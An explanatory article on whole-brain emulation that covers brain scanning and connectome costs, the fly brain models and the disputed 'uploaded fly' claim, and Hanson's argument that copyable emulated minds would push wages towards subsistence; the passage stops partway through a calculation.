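# Emulated human minds: how they could change the economy and culture, and how likely they are compared with AI

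## What an emulated mind is and where the idea came from

An emulated mind, or em, would be a computer program that simulates a particular person's brain and behaves as that person would. Nobody has made one. To do so, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model of its parts and connections, and run the model on a computer joined to a real or virtual body. Neuroscientists call this technique whole-brain emulation, while science fiction writers usually call it "uploading".

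The idea interests economists as well as neuroscientists because software is easy to copy. If an em could do a person's job, so could a million copies of it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that ems would soon outnumber biological humans, speed up economic growth and restart cultural evolution.

### What there is to copy

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the nerve cells that carry its signals. When a neuron receives enough signals from other cells, it fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike reaches other neurons at junctions called synapses. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), a neuron has about 3,000 to 6,000 synapses. Synapses differ in strength and kind, so the same spike may make one neuron more likely to fire, barely affect another and make a third less likely to fire.

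A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. It shows the wiring at one moment, but the wiring keeps changing. Synapses strengthen or weaken with use, and neurons grow new connections and prune old ones. These changes, called plasticity, are how a brain learns and remembers. An em would therefore need both the state of the original brain at the time of the scan, which holds what the person already knows, and the rules by which that state changes, which would let the em learn anything new.

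### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes two kinds of brain model. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, however it works internally. An emulation does this by reproducing the brain's internal causal processes, down to some chosen level of detail.

Their example is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns to predict the next word of a text) trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

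The model fails here because a person's writing records so little of their brain, and even a much fuller record might not be enough. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap from which the survey took its distinction, considers recording a person's experiences and actions over a whole lifetime. It estimates that the record would contain under 200 trillion bits, while the brain has at least 100 trillion synapse strengths to specify. That is at most about two bits per synapse, with none left to specify which neurons each synapse connects. The comparison is crude, because two brains that differ in many synapses might still behave alike, so a good imitation may need far less information than a copy.

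Sandberg and Bostrom also put the distinction in mathematical form. Let $x(t)$ be the brain's state at time $t$, $I$ its input and $O$ its output. Then

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

where $f$ is the rule by which the state changes and $g$ is the rule by which a state produces behaviour. A model with its own state $X$ and its own rules $F$ and $G$ simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It is an emulation if, in addition, $F$ is the same rule as $f$ once one pairs each state of the model with a state of the brain.

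Taken strictly, this standard probably can't be met. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial errors grow until the model no longer behaves like the original. But brains work despite their own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than that noise. Whatever the em then did would be something the original might have done.

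They also rely on a bigger underlying assumption, which they call scale separation. Below some level of detail, the finer details must not matter to the behaviour of the whole. For instance, a simple rule for a synapse's effect could stand in for all its chemistry. If no such level exists, they accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

Zanichelli and colleagues also wanted a threshold below which a model does not count as an emulation at all. They call it a minimal brain emulation, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the survey's companion website, list what it takes:

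- The model covers roughly all of the brain's neurons. The survey draws the line for a "whole brain" at 90% of them, the website at 95%.
- Its wiring follows an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses.
- It includes different types of cell, where a cruder model would repeat one standard neuron.
- Each neuron is at least a "point neuron", which adds up incoming signals and fires past a threshold but ignores the cell's shape.
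- It runs in time steps short enough to capture spikes.

This is a low standard. According to the survey, a model can meet it and still match the real brain badly. The standard doesn't include plasticity either, so a model that never learned anything could meet it. In his own essay, Schons, who led the project, also requires plasticity, some of the brain's non-neuronal cells, and chemical systems such as hormones. He writes that no existing model has all the parts he thinks necessary.

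### How AI differs

AI, by contrast, means software minds that engineers design or train without copying any brain. A language model starts with random internal settings. It predicts the next word of a text, and a training program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the settings, repeating this over an enormous body of writing. Engineers call the result a "neural network", but Schons points out in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) that it has very little in common with brain tissue. He calls language models highly successful brain simulations in that guide, but writes in his 2026 essay that they are not brain simulators at all, because their architecture is so different. The terms are evidently not yet settled, though on the survey's definitions "simulation" is the better fit wherever a model's output matches a person's.

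In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares making an em to porting a program, or moving it to a new kind of machine, and making AI to writing the program again from scratch. A programmer can port software without understanding how it works, as long as they understand the language it was written in. Similarly, the makers of an em would need good models of small parts such as neurons and synapses, but would not need to understand how billions of them add up to a mind.

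*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the survey, compares AI to glass crystals that sparkle like diamonds and brain emulation to diamonds grown in a laboratory. AI is no substitute for an emulation if a scientist wants to study the brain, but employers may be satisfied with AI that does the same work. Much of the case against an em economy rests on that possibility.

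### Whose brain

"Emulating a human brain" can mean three different things, and they are not equally hard.

The least personal goal is to emulate a generic human brain, which would think, learn and react as people do without copying any particular person. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains to build them.

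Emulating a recognisable individual is more demanding. Sandberg and Bostrom require that the emulation's activity resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and that it keep most of the person's memories and skills. They add a separate social test, which is whether the emulation can fill a role such as a job. At the limit, people who knew the person could not tell the copy's answers from the original's. Randal Koene (2006), a neuroscientist who has long promoted the idea, argues that starting from recognisably individual minds sets whole-brain emulation apart from the rest of applied neuroscience. This goal also changes what researchers have to measure. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, how much of one living brain anyone can observe then matters more than how many cells a computer can simulate.

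The most ambitious goal is an exact continuation of the person. The em would have to be the original, in the sense that someone about to be scanned could reasonably look forward to the em's future as their own. It's hard to see how any test of behaviour could show whether this had been achieved. Schons says nobody knows how accurate an emulation would have to be to preserve identity.

An em, in Hanson's sense, is a recognisable individual who can hold a job. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap stops just short of this. They examine what it would take to emulate an individual brain, but set aside whether the emulation could fill a job, be conscious or keep the person's identity, because these questions are poorly understood. They say it isn't obvious that emulating the brain would be enough to achieve these things. Emulating a generic brain might avoid part of the problem. It would have no trade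 at first, but if it could learn as people do, someone could train it once and copy the result.

### From uploads to ems

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea back to J.D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined artificial parts gradually replacing the living brain. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a computer stores the minds of a city's inhabitants and puts them into new bodies. Ralph Merkle wrote the first careful technical analysis in a 1989 report. He thought a complete map of the human brain's cellular connections was only a few decades away. At about the same time, Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* brought the idea to a wider public with a story in which software replaces a conscious brain neuron by neuron.

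According to Sandberg and Bostrom, Hanson's 1994 essay was the first to look at the economics of emulated minds. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and had come to think that designing intelligence might be one of the hardest tasks people would ever face. But computers kept getting faster, so there might come a time when hardware was powerful enough to run a mind and neuroscientists knew how to model the brain's small parts, but nobody knew how to write a mind. In that case, he expected "uploads", as he then called emulated minds, to come before human-level AI. He predicted that uploads would multiply very quickly, that wages would fall, and that evolution would begin to favour the uploads most willing to copy themselves and work for little. This period would end, he wrote, when human-level AI became available at a competitive hardware cost or when people understood the brain well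 enough to redesign it substantially.

The 2008 roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford the year before, which Hanson and Merkle both attended. The participants set aside social and philosophical questions and concentrated on what scanning, interpreting and running a brain would require. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a clear advantage over AI as a research goal because its end point was well defined, whereas nobody had a good measure of how far AI was from success.

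In 2016 Hanson expanded his essay into a book, *The Age of Em*, which gave ems their name. He assumes that emulation works and that human-level AI has not arrived, then uses standard results from physics, economics and other fields to work out what such a world would be like, including its wages and cities. Fitch notes in the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson's book puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

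The premise that human-level AI was far off has held up less well than the others. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson said he had asked researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far their field had come in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way to human-level abilities, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, getting the rest of the way would take another two to four centuries. By October 2025, Schons was writing in his guide that language models had already surpassed humans in many cognitive tasks.

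### What the economic argument assumes

Hanson's argument needs an em to do the same work as its original, but the em can otherwise be quite imperfect. Hanson suggests that an em with crude eyes and fingers could still write novels or do mathematics, and could move into other trades as its artificial body improved. He expects more serious flaws in many early attempts, which would get details such as the hormonal control of emotion wrong and produce minds that go mad or try to kill themselves.

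The argument does not depend on ems being conscious or being "really" the same people as their originals. If an em lawyer drafts sound contracts for less money than a human lawyer, wages for that work will fall whether or not the em feels anything. Hanson expects many people to believe that ems have feelings, because an em would have to act as if it had them, just as its original does.

That leaves the questions of how ems would affect population, wages, economic growth and culture if they came, and whether they would come before AI made them irrelevant.

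## How a brain could be copied into software, and how far the work has got

To emulate a human mind, researchers would have to preserve a brain, slice or expand it, and image it finely enough to see every synapse. They would then have to trace each neuron through the images, work out how each cell behaves, and run the resulting model in a body. The fruit fly is the most complex animal for which anyone has tried the whole sequence, and the fly models still leave out much of the fly's biology. In mice, researchers have traced only small pieces of the brain.

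### Preserving and imaging the brain

Researchers first record as much of a living brain's activity as they can, because they will need the recordings to set up the model and check it. Then they fix the brain, which means filling it with chemicals that lock its structure in place. This preserves the wiring as it was at that moment but permanently stops the activity, so they can't record any more of it afterwards.

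A person would have to die for their brain to be scanned in enough detail to copy, or have died just before. No known method can image single synapses throughout a living human brain. MRI is thousands of times too coarse, and light microscopes can image only about a millimetre deep.

Synapses are so small that images of the brain have to resolve details of about 10 to 15 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). In electron microscopy, researchers set the brain in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice. The images show shapes in shades of grey but very little chemistry, so two synapses with different receptors can look the same.

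In expansion microscopy, researchers make the tissue swell by soaking it in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies. Schons explains that an ordinary light microscope can't separate details smaller than about 200 nanometres. If the tissue swells to 20 times its original width, a 10-nanometre detail grows to 200 nanometres and becomes visible. Fluorescent labels can then pick out particular proteins, which helps to identify types of cell and synapse. But swelling can distort the tissue, and each round of labelling covers only a few proteins, so labelling a full set would require imaging the same tissue several times.

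Either way, the images take up an enormous amount of space. If each point in the image is a cube 10 nanometres across, a cubic millimetre of brain contains $(10^5)^3 = 10^{15}$ points. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres and a human brain about 1.2 million. At one byte per point, the totals are

$$\text{mouse: } 5 \times 10^{17} \text{ bytes}, \qquad \text{human: } 1.2 \times 10^{21} \text{ bytes}.$$

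Images of a mouse brain would take up an estimated 500 petabytes, which matches a 2023 projection by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Images of a human brain would take up an estimated 1.2 zettabytes, or 1.2 billion terabytes. The wiring diagram itself would need only a few petabytes, so a laboratory could delete most of the images once it trusted the tracing.

### Tracing the neurons

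Tracing turns the stack of images into a three-dimensional model of every neuron and its synapses. Laboratories divide large samples into slabs before imaging them, and the slabs don't fit back together perfectly. Google's researchers use a generative model, the kind of AI that produces pictures, to fill in the tissue at the seams, according to IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) explains that another program then starts from a single point inside a cell and collects all the other points that belong to the same cell.

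The software's two main mistakes are splitting one neuron into several pieces and joining separate neurons into one. People have to find and correct these errors, which is the slowest part of the work. Schons says that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has many more branches.

The largest complete wiring map so far covers a male fruit fly's brain and ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The team released the map in October 2025, according to HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025), and published it in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026). The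 reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At 2,000 hours per working year, that is about half an hour per neuron, in line with Schons's figure.

The cost of mapping connectomes has fallen a long way. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that the price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron for a human connectome to cost a billion dollars.

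He expects software to do most of this. PATHFINDER, a tracing program that Google released in 2025, was trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to recognise what real ones look like, and it rejects joins that look implausible. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart by labelling each one with its own combination of coloured proteins. Many of the experts Schons spoke to think proofreading is close to solved. But Januszewski and Jain, who work on these tools at Google, wrote in September 2026 that a fly brain still takes years of human effort to check and annotate.

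### What a human scan would cost

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, so all the figures for mice are projections, and the figures for humans are extrapolated from them. The Wellcome Trust's 2023 study estimated that imaging a mouse brain with 20 electron microscopes would take about five years and cost $200 to 300 million. It put proofreading at another $7 to 21 billion and the whole project at up to 17 years. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million might be enough. Proofreading accounts for nearly all of the difference. An 80-fold saving would cut the Wellcome Trust's proofreading estimate to between $90 and 260 million, but nobody has yet shown that saving on anything like a whole mouse brain. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

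Estimates of the cost of scanning a human brain run from about $1 billion to about $100 billion. The lower estimates depend on expansion microscopy becoming much faster. In one of the best demonstrations so far, a microscope took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue, measured before expansion. At that speed, one microscope would need about 900,000 years for a human brain. Newer microscopes, which light up a whole sheet of tissue at a time, collect images 56 times faster, so about 16,000 of them could finish in a year. At $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost roughly $3 to 4 billion, or nearer $1 billion if someone built them in bulk for little more than the price of the parts.

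But the fast microscopes do not yet have the resolution needed for tracing, so nobody has shown the required speed and resolution together. The calculation also leaves out nearly everything except the microscopes, including data storage. Even if the images were compressed to a hundredth of their size, storing them at typical cloud prices would cost a laboratory nearly $3 billion a year.

Electron microscopes already have high enough resolution, but they are slower and more expensive. Imaging a mouse brain would take twenty machines five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would take 240,000 microscope-years. Each machine costs between $500,000 and $10 million. If one cost $2 million and lasted five years, the machines for a human brain would cost about $100 billion in total.

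Schons also gets $100 billion, but by a different method. He multiplies the estimated cost of a first mouse connectome, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, by 1,000 and assumes today's prices for microscopes and storage. His total includes the tracing, which the low estimates leave out. He expects later brains to cost tens of billions each, since the laboratory would already own its microscopes. Most of the gap between the estimates therefore comes from different assumptions about how much faster microscopes will get and how much of the job to count, and the $1 billion figure is closer to an engineering target than to a price.

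### From wiring to activity

Researchers have to add rules of their own to turn a finished connectome into a working model. The connectome doesn't show how strong the signal is at each contact, how the contact changes with learning, or what a burst of a chemical such as octopamine would do to the circuit, as the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука explains in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026).

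Most whole-brain fly models use a rule called leaky integrate-and-fire. Let $V_i$ be the voltage of neuron $i$. Then

$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + I_i .$$

The voltage keeps leaking back towards its resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$, at a speed set by $\tau$, while the input $I_i$ from other cells pushes it up or down. When $V_i$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage resets. A spike in neuron $j$ affects neuron $i$ with a strength of

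$$w_{ij} = w \, s_j \, n_{ij} .$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, and it is the only quantity in the model that researchers count directly from the connectome. The sign $s_j$ is $+1$ if neuron $j$ excites other cells and $-1$ if it inhibits them, which software predicts from the appearance of the synapses. The model uses the same $w$, $\tau$ and threshold throughout the brain, because nobody can measure them for every cell.

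Recordings from living brains could replace some of the guesses, but current recordings capture too little of the brain's activity. The best optical methods follow about a million neurons in a mouse, some 20 times a second. Schons estimates that a full recording of a mouse brain would have to sample all 70 million neurons 200 times a second. That is 14 billion readings a second, about 700 times what the best methods achieve. A human brain would need 17.2 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons at once in any species.

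More recording might not be enough either. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that quite different model settings can often fit the same recording, so researchers also need to switch neurons on and off and see what changes. In a large brain, researchers would have to infer most cells' behaviour from their shape, wiring and molecules, which the survey lists as an unsolved problem. No one knows whether a model can safely leave out details such as gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons.

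### The worm and the 2024 fly

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had its connectome for 40 years. They have built models that reproduce particular behaviours, but no faithful emulation. Critics of brain emulation often bring this up, but Schons answers that the worm is unusually hard to record. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons, for a few minutes, in a worm held still. In a crawling worm they capture less than a third, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow.

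That explains the delay, but the worm's wiring diagram still seems to leave out something important. Measurements of how signals spread through the worm disagree with predictions based on its anatomy, as Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) note in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*.

The fruit fly has given better results. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues, working in Kristin Scott's laboratory at Berkeley, applied the integrate-and-fire rules to the connectome of a female fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They switched on the simulated neurons that sense sugar and watched the activity spread. Within a few steps it reached MN9, a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Real flies extend the proboscis when they touch something sweet.

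The model also predicted which cells would relay the signal and which ones would trigger the movement without any sugar. Shiu's team tested these predictions by using light to activate the same cells in living flies. Some failed, but Minnick and colleagues say that the experiments confirmed most of them. This is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about function, because the predictions could easily have been wrong, but it is narrow. Schons points out that the team kept most of the virtual brain silent so that it would not interfere with feeding, and the model did no flying, courting or learning.

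### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 a video of a virtual fly spread widely on social media. The fly walked across sand towards food, stopped to groom itself and began to eat, while neurons flickered beside it. The video was made by Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced the fly in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He thanked Robin Hanson among the company's advisers, so Hanson is not a disinterested party here.

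Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account from two days later, is much more cautious. The company had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the system goes through the same loop:

- Events in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg or dust settling on an antenna, switch on the matching sensory neurons.
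- Activity spreads through the brain model.
- The software reads a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has over 1,000 of them.
- Those readings tell ready-made controllers to walk, turn, groom or feed, and the controllers move the joints.

Eon's engineers chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand. They called the visual activity in the video "decorative" because it had little effect on what the fly did. The model had no plasticity, so the fly could not form long-term memories. The engineers also wrote that the result did not prove that structure alone could produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

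Andregg did not explain how he measured the 91%. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, a repost of the announcement by Eon's co-founder, gives a figure of 95% for Shiu's earlier model, which had no body. Neither number is the share of a fly's behaviour that Eon had reproduced.

Neuroscientists objected strongly. Their main complaint, set out in the newsletter Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, is that the body model already had walking and grooming built in. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command such as "go forward" into coordinated steps, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the whole connectome and produce much the same video.

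*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) describes a map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, the map challenges the idea that control is centralised, because local circuits handle much of it. A model of the brain without the nerve cord therefore leaves out much of what controls a fly.

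The Carboncopies Foundation, which itself promotes brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body programmed to balance and walk can turn almost any signal, even random noise, into movement that looks like a fly's. An emulation should therefore be judged by whether it shows the same patterns of activity as a living fly's brain, including its internal compass and its shifts between states, rather than by whether it reaches the food. To count as an upload, it should also carry the memories of one particular fly.

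Andregg told *The Verge* that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope replied that, by that standard, Shiu's model would have been a partial upload before Eon worked on it, and so would any model that used some wiring data. The critics' argument is stronger. Eon built a useful link between a brain model and a body, but the video can't show how much the brain model contributed.

Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how misleading such a video can be. They linked the connectome of the *C. elegans* worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly body through an artificial neural network. They trained this network by trial and error to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a fly, but this is obviously not evidence of how either animal works, because the training had made up for a brain from the wrong species.

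*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a controller with the fly's wiring built into its design. Researchers had to train the controller before it could move a fly's body, so the fact that it walked well afterward is only weak evidence that the original wiring would have produced good walking.

### Measured wiring against scrambled wiring

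In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues ran a better test, which left out the training and compared the real connectome with a false one in the same body. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from the female brain-and-cord map and kept every setting of Shiu's model at its published value. Two fixed rules linked the network to NeuroMechFly. Smells and approaching objects set the firing of sensory neurons, and the firing of motor neurons set leg movement. Neurons that favour approach or avoidance, and one pair of steering neurons, adjusted the turns.

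For comparison, they scrambled the network so that each neuron kept its number of connections and its excitatory or inhibitory effect, but was connected to different neurons. Twenty simulated flies, each with its own starting conditions, then searched nine arenas with 32 sources of odour hidden behind walls.

| Simulated fly | Odour sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
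| Scrambled wiring | 5.80 (18%) |
| Measured wiring, mushroom body disabled | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

The mushroom body is a part of the fly's brain that handles smells and learning. When the team replayed a successful fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, the fly reached only 2% of the sources. The body was the same each time, so it can't be the reason the measured wiring did so much better. Eon's demonstration lacked this comparison.

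This still isn't an emulated fly. The researchers used what biologists already knew about approach and avoidance neurons to decide how the fly should turn. When a steering neuron called DNa02 drove the legs harder on one side, the simulated fly turned away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. The simulated fly could evidently find the food with part of its steering backwards, which supports Carboncopies' warning against judging an emulation by its success at a task.

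Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 known pathways without the body, using pass criteria they had written down beforehand. Seven passed outright, including the sugar response and a circuit that detects looming objects. Signals generally got through wherever a pathway supplied at least 2% of its target's input. One failure involved the giant fibre, a large neuron that makes a real fly take off by exciting a motor neuron in the nerve cord. In the model, the signal died out between the two cells, which communicate largely through gap junctions that the connectome doesn't include. The signal went through once the researchers added a link by hand to stand in for the gap junctions.

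### Why learning is the hardest part

Shiu's model and Eon's both keep every synapse at a fixed strength, as most brain models do. A human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for a few seconds or minutes, but it would form no new memories, so it could hardly do a job.

To add learning, researchers need the rules of plasticity. Some changes in the brain fade within a second, while others build up over days or weeks. Ideally, researchers would image the same brain before and after the animal learns something, but electron and expansion microscopy both destroy the tissue. Methods that leave the animal alive can't follow every synapse across a whole brain.

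One way around this is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and fix different dishes after different delays, so that each dish shows one stage of the change. But nobody knows how many combinations of cell type, stimulus and chemical state researchers would have to test, or whether neurons in a dish follow the same rules as neurons in a working brain.

Mistakes in these rules could matter a lot. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, can stop people from forming new memories while they go on talking. An em with slightly wrong rules might likewise seem fine at first, then diverge from the original person as it learned the wrong things or failed to learn at all. A short test would probably miss this.

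Researchers have made some progress in modelling learning. Januszewski and Jain report that a team led by Columbia University combined a connectome with other data to explain learning in one circuit of the elephantnose fish. They call this the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. In flies, experiments on living animals had shown that dopamine weakens certain synapses leaving the mushroom body when a fly learns to avoid an odour. Minnick and colleagues added this rule to their simulated fly, and after training it turned away from an odour that it had previously approached.

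At first, training the model on one smell also weakened its response to another. Each smell activated 68% of the mushroom body's main cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, so different smells activated almost the same cells. The researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, which brought the activity close to that of real flies. After that, the response to an unrelated smell weakened only 13 to 28% as much as the response to the trained one. So the model can learn, but both the learning rule and the target for the correction came from years of experiments on living flies. Nobody has anything comparable for most synapses in a human brain.

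### Fish, mice and humans

Researchers would learn most from recording an animal's brain activity and also mapping the wiring of the same brain. According to Schons, a group from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish as it performed tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost over $10 million since 2019. By September 2026 Google had released a preliminary version of the combined data, but a fully proofread map was still to come. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle whose staff helped write the 2025 survey, reports that scientists think full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly could be three to eight years away.

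In mice, a consortium called MICrONS has recorded the activity and mapped the wiring of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the brain. The wiring map was still being proofread when Schons wrote in 2026. Computer models of the mouse brain also cover only part of it. The Allen Institute mentions one with 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex, about 0.3% of the neurons in the brain.

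In late 2026, the San Francisco start-up Exin connected the AI model Claude Opus 5 to a live mouse for three nights, according to IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*. The AI chose what the mouse would see and hear, predicted how it would respond, compared the prediction with the mouse's brain waves, muscle signals and movements, and updated its model of the mouse. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night. Its predictions improved each night, though Exin's chief executive said that single responses and responses to unfamiliar stimuli were still hard to predict. The company calls the result a "digital twin", but in the survey's terms it is a simulation, because it copies none of the mouse's wiring.

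The largest human-scale attempt is a 2024 simulation from Fudan University in China, with 86 billion simplified neurons running on about 14,000 GPUs, the chips that also run AI. According to Schons, it simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed, which took about ten hours. The chips spent much of that time waiting for signals from one another, so faster processors alone would not have helped much.

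The Fudan team had no human connectome, so they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. The scan could not show individual cells, and the team gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, when real neurons have five to ten times as many. The work showed that a supercomputer can simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains, but the simulation could not have reproduced the researcher's mind.

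## How cheap copying could make ems most of the population

Hanson's economic argument starts from the difference in cost between making an em and copying it. If engineers could scan a skilled worker's brain and run a reliable em of that person, the first em would be very expensive. A second would need only another computer and the energy to run it, without another scan, childhood or training.

### From one lawyer to millions

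In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would have to start from scratch because the original keeps her job, spouse and possessions. She would agree if she thought the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its own hardware, as long as its wages would also cover the repayments.

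The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes their wage down a little, but copying continues until the wage reaches the lowest she would accept. Other contract lawyers then have to accept that wage or find different work. The result is more contract lawyers than before, a large share of them copies of her, earning much less.

Other trades would follow. If no em had the right training, a copy could borrow money to learn the job, though this would slow the process. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) gives the example of Google, which could fill a thousand programming jobs by finding one very good programmer and copying her a thousand times.

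Wages could stop falling at the level below which no capable em thinks a copy worth making, or at the subsistence level, which just covers the cost of keeping an em running. Hanson accepts that few people today would work for subsistence wages, so at first their values would keep wages higher. But the people willing to accept the least would make the most copies, and the copies would share that willingness. Investors would also seek out these people as the most likely to repay their loans. Over many rounds of copying, wages should therefore fall close to the cost of hardware and energy.

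In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. If that cost were $1 an hour, most wages would be below about $4.

The argument is a version of one that Thomas Malthus made in 1798. He held that population can grow faster than the resources that feed it, so it keeps growing until most people are poor. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) calls this logically inescapable for anyone who accepts the premises and waits long enough. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, writes on Econlib that the model has failed badly for biological humans for centuries, but would finally hold if people could copy minds like software.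 Human parents need about 20 years to raise a worker, and over the last few centuries output has grown faster than population. But a factory could make em hardware as fast as any other machine.

Hanson gives a more formal version in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Let $P$ be the price of a computer that can do one person's work, $I$ the yearly interest rate, and $d$ the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. Anyone who buys the computer must earn back the interest and the loss in its value, so competition pushes the yearly wage $w$ to

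$$w = (I + d)\,P .$$

If the computer costs $10,000, the interest rate is 5%, and computer prices halve every two years (so $d$ is about 35%), the wage is about $4,000 a year and also halves every two years. The model leaves out the cost of energy. It applies to any machine that can replace a worker, whether the machine runs an em or AI.

### What has to be true

Ems would outnumber humans only if several conditions held at once:

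- **Running an em costs less than hiring a human.** Otherwise ems remain a curiosity or a luxury. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that ems cheap enough for one job would be cheap enough for every job. That is too strong, because wages vary so much. An em that cost $50 an hour might replace a lawyer but not a cleaner.
- **Manufacturers can expand the supply of hardware quickly.** If they can't, ems bid against one another for the existing computers until the rent takes nearly all of their wages. The ems would still be poor, but there would be few of them, human wages would stay high, and most of the gains would go to whoever owned the computers.
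- **At least a few skilled people agree to copying.** If nobody agrees, there are no ems. If only one or two do, they can agree between themselves to keep their wages high. Hanson thinks a small number would be enough to prevent this.
- **Some country allows copying.** A ban in one country would move the ems to another. Hanson also argues that a delay would make the eventual change more sudden and more unequal, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime. A worldwide ban could work, but he thinks it would require surveillance that governments would struggle to maintain.
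- **The people or firms making copies compete.** A single seller could make fewer copies and charge more for each, which would leave fewer ems on higher wages.
- **Nothing cheaper can do the same work.** If AI can, human wages may fall anyway, but employers will buy AI and leave ems unused. Given how far AI has already come, this is the most doubtful of the conditions.

### How many ems the world could pay for

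Let $S$ be the amount that employers spend on em labour each year and $c$ the hourly cost of running one em. A year has 8,760 hours, so an em that runs nonstop costs $8{,}760\,c$. If wages have fallen to subsistence, all of $S$ goes on running costs, and the number of ems is

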